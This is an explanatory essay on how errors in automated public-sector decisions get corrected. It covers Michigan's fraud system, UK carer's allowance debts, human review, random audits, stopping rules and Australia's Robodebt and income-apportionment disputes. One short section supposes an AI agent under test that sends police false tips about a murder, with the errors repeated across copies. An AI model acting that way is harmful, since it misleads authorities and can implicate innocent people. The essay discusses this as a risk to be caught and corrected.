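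In July 2022 Michigan's highest court ruled 4–3 that about 40,000 workers could sue for damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). That autumn, seven years after switching the system off, Michigan settled a class action for $20 million, which would come to $500 each if split equally among 40,000 people.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for errors. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

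### £83.30 a week

Small sums can also build up within one person's life. In England and Wales, carer's allowance pays £83.30 a week to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. Carers may also have a job, but they lose the whole allowance for any week in which they earn more than £196 after tax and expenses. In *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, Sayce (2025) investigated for the government how this rule had left so many carers in debt.

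A carer who earns £198 every week is £2 over the limit. In a year she earns £104 more than the rules allow and runs up a debt of 52 × £83.30, or about £4,332.

The Department for Work and Pensions often had the information to stop this early, because the tax authority sent it an alert when earnings data suggested that a carer had gone over the limit. From 2019 to 2024, officials examined only about half of the alerts. The department used an algorithm to choose the ones that seemed likely to uncover the most money, and it could meet its savings targets without examining the rest. The carer in the example would have owed £333 if an official had acted on an alert after four weeks, but more than £10,000 after two and a half years.

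Debts of that size are unusual. In 2023/24 the department identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, including 339 of more than £10,000. The average overpayment was £988, down from £1,471 four years earlier, which suggests the department was catching them sooner. Even so, one in five carers who worked while receiving the allowance between 2019 and 2024 had a recorded overpayment, and there may be more among the unexamined alerts.

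Entitlement is weekly, and each payment is £83.30. When errors go undetected for long enough, they add up to a serious debt. The multiplication is the same as in the second formula, except that all the errors fall on one person. Anyone who rated the stakes one payment at a time would call them low, because each payment is small and the department can correct it.

Many of these carers really had gone over the limit, but Sayce blamed the system more than the carers because they couldn't work out from the rules what they had to report. Suppose a carer earns £150 one week and £230 the next. Her average is £190, so she keeps the allowance if officials average her earnings. If they don't, she loses it every second week, which costs her £2,166 a year. The regulations allowed averaging, but in 2020 the department gave staff much narrower guidance, and staff told Sayce that averaging almost never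 happened. The reverse had happened in Michigan, where software averaged people's earnings when it shouldn't have.

Some carers may be repaying money that the department owes them. Seventy per cent of people on carer's allowance also claim universal credit or another means-tested benefit, and universal credit falls by a pound for every pound of the allowance. So when officials cancel the allowance for past weeks, the carer has usually been underpaid universal credit for the same weeks. The two computer systems don't share data, so she has to know about the underpayment and ask for the arrears herself.

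According to the UK government's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, the department is now reassessing overpayments from April 2015 to September 2025. In April, a minister set out plans for cases that the faulty guidance may have affected (UK Parliament, 2026). Officials will have to work through ten years of debts before it becomes clearer how many were wrong.

### Don't human officials do the same?

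The 2020 guidance is also good evidence for the view that critics are too hard on software. Officials, not a program, misapplied the averaging rule to carers for years by following a document. Written instructions to staff can produce correlated errors much as code does, and agencies made such errors long before they had computers.

Human errors with no shared cause are no easier to deal with, because nobody can search for them. In the Medicare Advantage audit, clinical staff had reviewed the requests, but most of the wrong denials still stood. An insurer could not have found those denials with a database query, because each depended on how someone had read a particular medical file.

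Correlated errors are worse than scattered ones if nobody looks for them, but better if somebody does, because a single software fault can be much easier to repair than many separate misjudgments. If the 80,000 errors that cost $1,000 each come from thousands of separate misjudgments, the agency depends on appeals, and $76.8 million of harm remains. If they come from one faulty rule, the agency can correct the rule, find every file it affected and refund everyone. That leaves the $12 million that people lost while they waited.

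Michigan's experience partly supports this. The agency could stop all its automatic fraud findings at once, which would have been much harder with several hundred clerks who each had their own habits. Once it accepted that quarterly averaging was wrong, it could reverse thousands of findings for that one reason. The software made a complete correction possible, but the agency began the full review only under pressure from a congressman, a lawsuit and federal regulators, and staff then had to go through the files over two years.

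People can also slow the harm from a bad rule by declining to apply it. Before MiDAS, the agency's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh. CSG, a consulting company that advised on the project, recommended changing this "culture". The reluctance was presumably uneven and must have let some real fraud through, but it also kept the error rate for accusations down as no logic tree would. CSG also advised having examiners review the computer's recommendations, but the agency let the software decide. The investigators it kept had to use the same logic trees, much as British officials had to use the 2020 guidance. Neither group could do much to correct an error repeated across cases, because their instructions contained it.

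### When an AI agent makes the mistake

AI agents make small decisions too, and the people affected may not know an agent is involved. For example, an agent being tested with live internet access might send a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police could mark the tip as spam, and the developer could take two months to notice.

One spam tip to an authority does very little harm. A delay in correcting the error matters more, because an agent can act so often. Suppose copies of a model carry out a million tasks a week, and one task in 100,000 ends in a false report to an authority. That is 10 false reports a week, or about 90 after two months. These errors would be correlated, because every copy shares the same tendencies.

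The developer could also act on all copies at once, for instance by cutting off their internet access. It could stop them quickly once it knew about the problem and decided to act.

Appeals would help almost no one here. The police can discard a tip but cannot contest it, and they could not know that other offices might have received similar ones. A real person falsely accused in a tip would probably not hear of it until a detective called.

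## What makes automated decisions correctable in practice?

Appeals leave most errors uncorrected, and the smallest errors are the least likely to be reviewed. Anyone who still wants to automate low-stakes decisions could add conditions to the reversibility criterion so that correcting errors depends less on the people affected. Proposals range from limiting what software may decide to searching old files for people harmed by wrong decisions. Some are inexpensive, but the evidence for them is uneven, and for one or two it consists mostly of calculations.

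### Letting software say only yes

An agency can let software grant requests but never refuse them. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit. The software approves the 70,000 who clearly meet the rules and passes the other 30,000 to officers. Nobody is refused a benefit because a program misread a payslip, so it matters less that few people contest refusals. The agency still pays for officers to study the hard cases, but the officers have more time for each.

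An automated decision must count as a "yes" only if it grants everything the person asked for. Granting a benefit at too low a rate denies part of it, and a claimant who reads that her application succeeded has little reason to check the amount.

Finland also exempts some favourable decisions from its rule that people must be able to challenge automated ones, but someone who is granted too much may have to repay it. Suppose 2 per cent of the 70,000 approvals overpay by $200 each. If the agency reclaims the money, 1,400 people each owe $200 because of its mistake. If it writes the money off, the agency bears the $280,000 loss instead.

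Australia has moved some way towards writing such debts off. The Department of Social Services' *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system* announced that the government would waive accidental debts of up to $250, and forecast that this would remove about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26. Collecting debts this small often costs more than they are worth.

Write-offs are harder to justify for large overpayments, so an agency that approves payments quickly also has to check them quickly. The Dutch tax authority sometimes took five years to check.

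### When does human review catch errors?

Another proposal is to have a person check each decision before it takes effect, as Canada required at its two highest impact levels. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewed the research on such checks and adopted four conditions for an effective one in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The reviewer must have a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, and real authority to disagree, and must want to protect the people affected.

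Even expert reviewers often miss errors. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI program. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. Explanations don't reliably solve this. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. They chose worse when an AI program gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

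Reviewers may also have the wrong aims. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, using one program designed to reduce bias and one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

In Poland, employment advisers could override a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. But they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Lack of time alone can turn a review into a formality. A reviewer who gets through 400 files in an eight-hour day has, on average, 72 seconds for each.

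Outsiders cannot easily tell whether reviewers are doing their job. An audit of VioGén, the program Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Their review was perfect if the program was wrong only in the 5 per cent of cases they overruled. But if the program was wrong in 10 per cent of cases, they missed at least half of its errors.

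X-ray security screening has a more direct test, which the EDPS recommends as a model. Software inserts images of fake weapons at unpredictable moments and tells the screener afterwards whether she caught them. A benefits agency could similarly slip files that it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' queue. If they catch 60 out of 100, the agency learns that they find about 60 per cent of errors of that kind, give or take 10 percentage points. (It learns nothing about kinds of error it didn't think to plant.)

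Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the program's answer, which makes it harder to simply agree with it. But fully judging every file independently would cost about as much as reviewing them without the software, so an agency can afford to do this for only some of its decisions.

### Checking a random sample

An agency that can't properly review every automated decision can still estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample. Suppose officers redo 1,000 randomly chosen decisions from scratch and find 200 errors. The estimated error rate is about 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000), or 2.5 percentage points either way. The margin hardly depends on how many decisions the program has made, so a sample of 1,000 would be enough for 50,000 decisions or 5 million.

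If each file takes two hours, the audit takes 2,000 hours, a little more than one officer works in a year. The invented program with the 20 per cent error rate does $800,000 of harm a week, so an audit that stops it even one week earlier prevents far more harm than the audit costs.

Unlike appeal figures, a random sample includes people who never noticed an error or gave up, as the Medicare Advantage audit did.

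Sampling has weaknesses too. As the EDPS points out, officers see the files after the decisions have taken effect, and an error outside the sample may stay uncorrected. A sample can also miss a fault that is rare or affects a small group. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. Or suppose software gets half its decisions wrong for the 2 per cent of claimants who have two jobs, and makes no other mistakes. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of these claimants and 10 errors, an error rate of 1 per cent, which looks tolerable. If officers also checked 200 claimants with two jobs, they would find about 100 errors, which would make the problem obvious. The agency has to guess which groups to check, but complaints can help it choose.

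### Starting small, with a rule for stopping

An audit corrects nothing if the agency ignores it. Robodebt, for example, went ahead after a manager stopped the brief on its pilot. A stopping rule is meant to prevent this by committing the agency, before launch, to switching the software off if a test gives a certain result.

Suppose the agency will accept an error rate of 2 per cent. It lets the software make 2,000 decisions, has officers redo 200 of them, and promises to stop if nine or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, the chance of stopping needlessly is only about 2 per cent. If the true rate is 20 per cent, the agency will almost certainly stop after wronging 400 people, instead of the 80,000 it would have wronged over 400,000 decisions.

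The rule is less reliable at catching moderate faults. At an error rate of 5 per cent, about one sample in three would contain eight errors or fewer, and the agency would carry on. So the agency has to keep sampling as the volume grows.

Starting small delays the savings. If the software saves $10 a decision and could have made another 30,000 decisions during the test, the delay costs $300,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the software gets a fifth of its decisions wrong, at $1,000 an error, the delay also prevents an expected $300,000 of harm (0.05 × 6,000 × $1,000). So the test is worth its cost if the chance of such a fault is above 5 per cent, and otherwise may not be. But the claimants bear the harm, so the agency will be tempted to skip the test even when the chance is higher.

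An agency may also break its promise. Publishing the rule and having an outside auditor count the errors would at least make it embarrassing for the agency to carry on after a bad result.

### Learning from lost appeals

Appeals can show what kind of mistake to look for, but not how common it is, because people choose whether to appeal. Somebody has to read the rulings together to find these mistakes, and nobody did during Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise important legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the new tribunal publish its significant first-instance rulings on social security.

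The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined whether agencies were doing this kind of thing. It covered Services Australia, the Department of Home Affairs, the National Disability Insurance Agency and the workers' compensation agency Comcare, which together accounted for about 96 per cent of new tribunal cases between July 2023 and May 2024. The investigators read the agencies' procedures and interviewed staff, but didn't speak to the people who had appealed.

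All four agencies had procedures for spotting significant cases and deciding whether to appeal. But only Comcare and the disability agency had an agency-wide strategy for learning from the tribunal, and neither had published it. When agencies lost a case they considered minor, they usually carried out the ruling and moved on, even if they thought it was wrong. That is reasonable for a dispute about one person's payslip, but risky if a hundred people have the same dispute and different staff handle each case.

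Settlements received even less attention. Up to 81 per cent of Centrelink cases that reached a second tribunal review ended in a settlement, but Services Australia didn't generally track the reasons. It told the investigators that applicants often settled after an official explained the problem in more detail. If so, the agency could include that detail in its first letter, which would also reach people who never appeal. The Ombudsman suggested that all four agencies consider doing this, and recommended that senior managers receive quarterly reports on trends, overturn rates and settlements.

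Comcare is the study's best example of success. It set targets for resolving disputes, had its lawyers advise the staff who make initial decisions, and reviewed progress every month. It credits this approach with cutting its open tribunal cases from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in June 2023. But the study also lists 1,322 workers' compensation cases on hand in May 2024, so either the two counts cover different things or the gain did not last. An agency can also reduce its open cases by settling faster, without improving its initial decisions.

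An agency that relies on appeals to find errors could take a long time to detect them, even if it studies every ruling. The median tribunal case took 16 weeks for Services Australia and 127 weeks for Home Affairs. A program that makes 4,000 decisions a week would make 64,000 decisions in 16 weeks and 508,000 in 127 weeks.

### When the department disagrees with the tribunal

Since Robodebt, Australia has had another large dispute over how to calculate welfare debts. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) describes income apportionment, a method Centrelink used from at least the early 1990s until December 2020. A payslip often covered days in two benefit fortnights without showing which days the person had worked. In those cases, Centrelink spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered, but the law required it to count income in the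 fortnight when the person first earned, derived or received it.

Apportionment could make a debt too high or too low. Suppose a student gets a benefit of $400 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. If she earns $600 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second, her benefit should fall by $250. Apportionment counts $300 in each fortnight and takes off $100 twice, so she gains $50. If she instead earns $1,500 in the first fortnight, she should lose that fortnight's $400 and keep all of the next. Apportionment counts $750 in each and takes off $325 twice, so she loses $250 too much.

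This was a rule for calculating debts, not software, but it repeated the same mistake across many files, as a faulty program would. In early 2021 the tribunal rejected the method in some cases and accepted it in others. Services Australia stopped raising such debts that year. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* reports that the Ombudsman found the method unlawful in August 2023 and that both departments involved had accepted this.

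They still had to work out how to recalculate the debts. In August 2024 the tribunal's decision in a test case, known as FTXB, cast doubt on the department's method. Two months later, the department announced that it would keep reviewing debts according to its own reading of the law.

The courts sided with the department in a case that looked a lot like Robodebt. Matthew Chaplin had received youth allowance while working at a grocery store in 2014–15, and his payslips showed only weekly totals. He argued that if nobody could tell in which fortnight he had earned the money, it could not count at all, as Dino (2026) explains in *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*. The Federal Court rejected this argument in July 2025. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, unanimously dismissed his appeal on June 17, 2026, in *Chaplin v Secretary,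 Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). In cases like his, officials should count the income in the fortnight when the person received it.

An agency that disagrees with a tribunal is sometimes right, so requiring it to apply every adverse ruling to everyone would sometimes spread the tribunal's mistakes. The department also disclosed its position, unlike the officials who kept Robodebt going. The Ombudsman quotes a judge in the Robodebt class action who said the government should have followed the tribunal's Robodebt decisions or appealed them so that a court could settle the question.

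A court settled the matter this time, but only because one recipient, Chaplin, persisted for seven years after his first debt notice. He had free lawyers. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) quotes him as saying the case was also for people who "aren't in a position to fight". A department that wants certainty about a method it uses on everyone could pay for a test case itself, and the Australian Taxation Office has long had a programme for this.

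### Holding off while a dispute runs

People kept repaying apportioned debts for more than two years after Services Australia stopped raising new ones, because it did not pause recovery until October 2023. The Royal Commission recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while a person is disputing it, unless the law expressly authorises recovery (recommendation 18.1).

Pausing collection costs the agency little when the debt is small and the review is quick. If the café worker disputes her $400 debt and the review takes 49 days, the agency loses about $2.70 in interest at 5 per cent a year. If the debt turns out to be wrong, the pause may have saved her from missing her rent. Some people who know they owe the money might dispute it to delay paying, but keeping $400 for seven more weeks is worth little to anyone who isn't desperate.

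Pausing a benefit suspension is riskier because the agency has to keep paying. A jobseeker on $400 a week would receive $2,800 during a seven-week review, and if she lost, she might have to repay all of it.

The pause also protects only those who dispute the decision. The government accepted recommendation 18.1 in 2023, yet Centrelink pauses repayments during a review only if the person asks. Someone who doesn't know to ask could make months of repayments before winning her review. It would be safer to pause automatically when a review begins, or to give everyone a few weeks before collection starts.

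Long pauses also do harm. By 2025 the Department of Social Services had about 148,000 apportioned debts on hold, averaging $7,880. Some people reported that an unresolved debt had made it harder to get a loan or a job. The department calculated that if each of about 160,000 paused cases reduced someone's quality of life by 0.5 per cent, the harm would come to $196 million a year. The 0.5 per cent is an assumption, so the total is only illustrative, but years of waiting plausibly do more harm than a prompt demand for the right amount. A pause therefore needs a deadline for the review.

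### Correcting every case without being asked

Of the safeguards, system-wide correction does the most for people who never complain, but the work it takes also varies the most. HMRC could work from its list of suspended child benefit payments. Income apportionment, by contrast, may have affected about 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and owed by some 3 million people. The records didn't show which debts Centrelink had actually apportioned, so an official would have to open each file.

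The department sampled 970 debts, chosen to represent the different payments and years. The method had affected 614 of them, or 63 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Staff could recalculate only 409, because the other files lacked enough information about earnings.

| Result of recalculation | Debts | Share of the 409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, but the person still owed something | 243 | 59% |
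| Reduced to zero or below | 29 | 7% |
| Higher | 126 | 31% |
| No change | 11 | 3% |

The median change was less than $100. The government learned more from this audit than from decades of appeals, and the results made full correction look unattractive. Recalculating one debt takes between 7.5 and 30 hours. Even at 7.5 hours each, recalculating 63 per cent of the 5.5 million would take about 26 million hours, or a year's work for some 15,000 officials. Most people would get back a small sum or nothing, and almost a third would owe more, though the government could have chosen not to collect the extra.

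The department also considered refunding everyone, which would have meant repaying many debts that people really owed. It chose instead to ask Parliament to make the method lawful retroactively, and to offer payments to those who applied. Parliament agreed in December 2025. The Act validates apportionment of income earned between July 1991 and December 6, 2020 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). People can no longer have a debt recalculated on the ground that the method was unlawful. A decision that is reversible in law can therefore become irreversible if the legislature finds the correction too expensive.

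The department argued that the method was reasonable because it had gone "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". This is weak evidence, because a student whose debt was $80 too high could not have worked that out from her letter and would have had little reason to spend a day contesting it. The department's better argument was its sample, which showed that errors went in both directions and were mostly small.

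The payments are worth up to $600 for each eligible debt, according to Lye (2026), the head of the department. They cover debts for periods from September 20, 2003, according to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, and applications close on January 29, 2027. A person has to learn about the scheme, suspect that it applies to a debt she probably repaid years ago, and apply. Much the same obstacles stop people from appealing. The department expected some people who struggle to deal with government to miss out, and Victoria Legal Aid has urged the government to contact those affected.

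The government could have done more without being asked. The department estimated that 52 per cent of the people concerned no longer received payments and would have to update their details before it could refund them. Centrelink was already paying the rest, about 1.4 million people, and could have sent them a modest flat sum automatically, though some of the money would have gone to people whose debts the method had never affected.

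If Centrelink had marked each debt it calculated by apportionment, it could have found all the affected people with one search. Finland's KEHA Centre must keep suitable case records for at least five years, but that minimum is short given that the average apportioned debt at Centrelink was 19 years old. Software can store this information at almost no cost, but only if someone asks for it before the system makes its first decision.

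Sometimes an agency can also remove the cause of an error. In December 2020, Australia simplified how people report income, which ended apportionment for later payments. Most employers now send payroll data to the government each time they pay staff, and Centrelink uses it to fill in people's income reports. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), this should prevent some overpayments, and so some debts.

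### What has Australia changed since Robodebt?

Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations concern automation in general. Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The framework would provide a clear path to review, require plain-language explanations, and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could use random samples to estimate an agency's error rate even if the agency didn't want it measured.

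The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. It committed to developing a legal framework and ensuring "appropriate oversight", but promised only to consider the idea of an auditing body, which is all the Royal Commission had asked for.

Changes to appeals have gone further. The new tribunal opened in October 2024, and the government revived the Administrative Review Council, which advises on how the review system works. The council's *Social security inquiry* began in 2025 and covers, among other things, why people may not challenge decisions. As in the old system, the department still usually takes no part in the first tribunal review, so its staff may not hear the arguments against a faulty method until someone appeals again.

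The government has been slower to limit how long it can pursue debts. It accepted in principle the Royal Commission's recommendation to restore a six-year limit on recovery, but there was still no limit in June 2026, according to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026). People can therefore face demands after they have lost the records they need to respond, the statement notes. A six-year limit would stop the government from recovering some valid debts, but it would also give agencies a reason to find their mistakes while people still have their payslips.

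The latest test is the system that unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments. The government resumed some cancellations in late October 2026, after a pause of more than two years. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged it to drop the plan because of unresolved legal concerns. According to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), there were more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in a single year before the pause. At that rate, a fault in 1 per cent of cases would wrongly stop about 15 people's payments every week. Checking 50 random cancellations a week would give officers about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one error that week.
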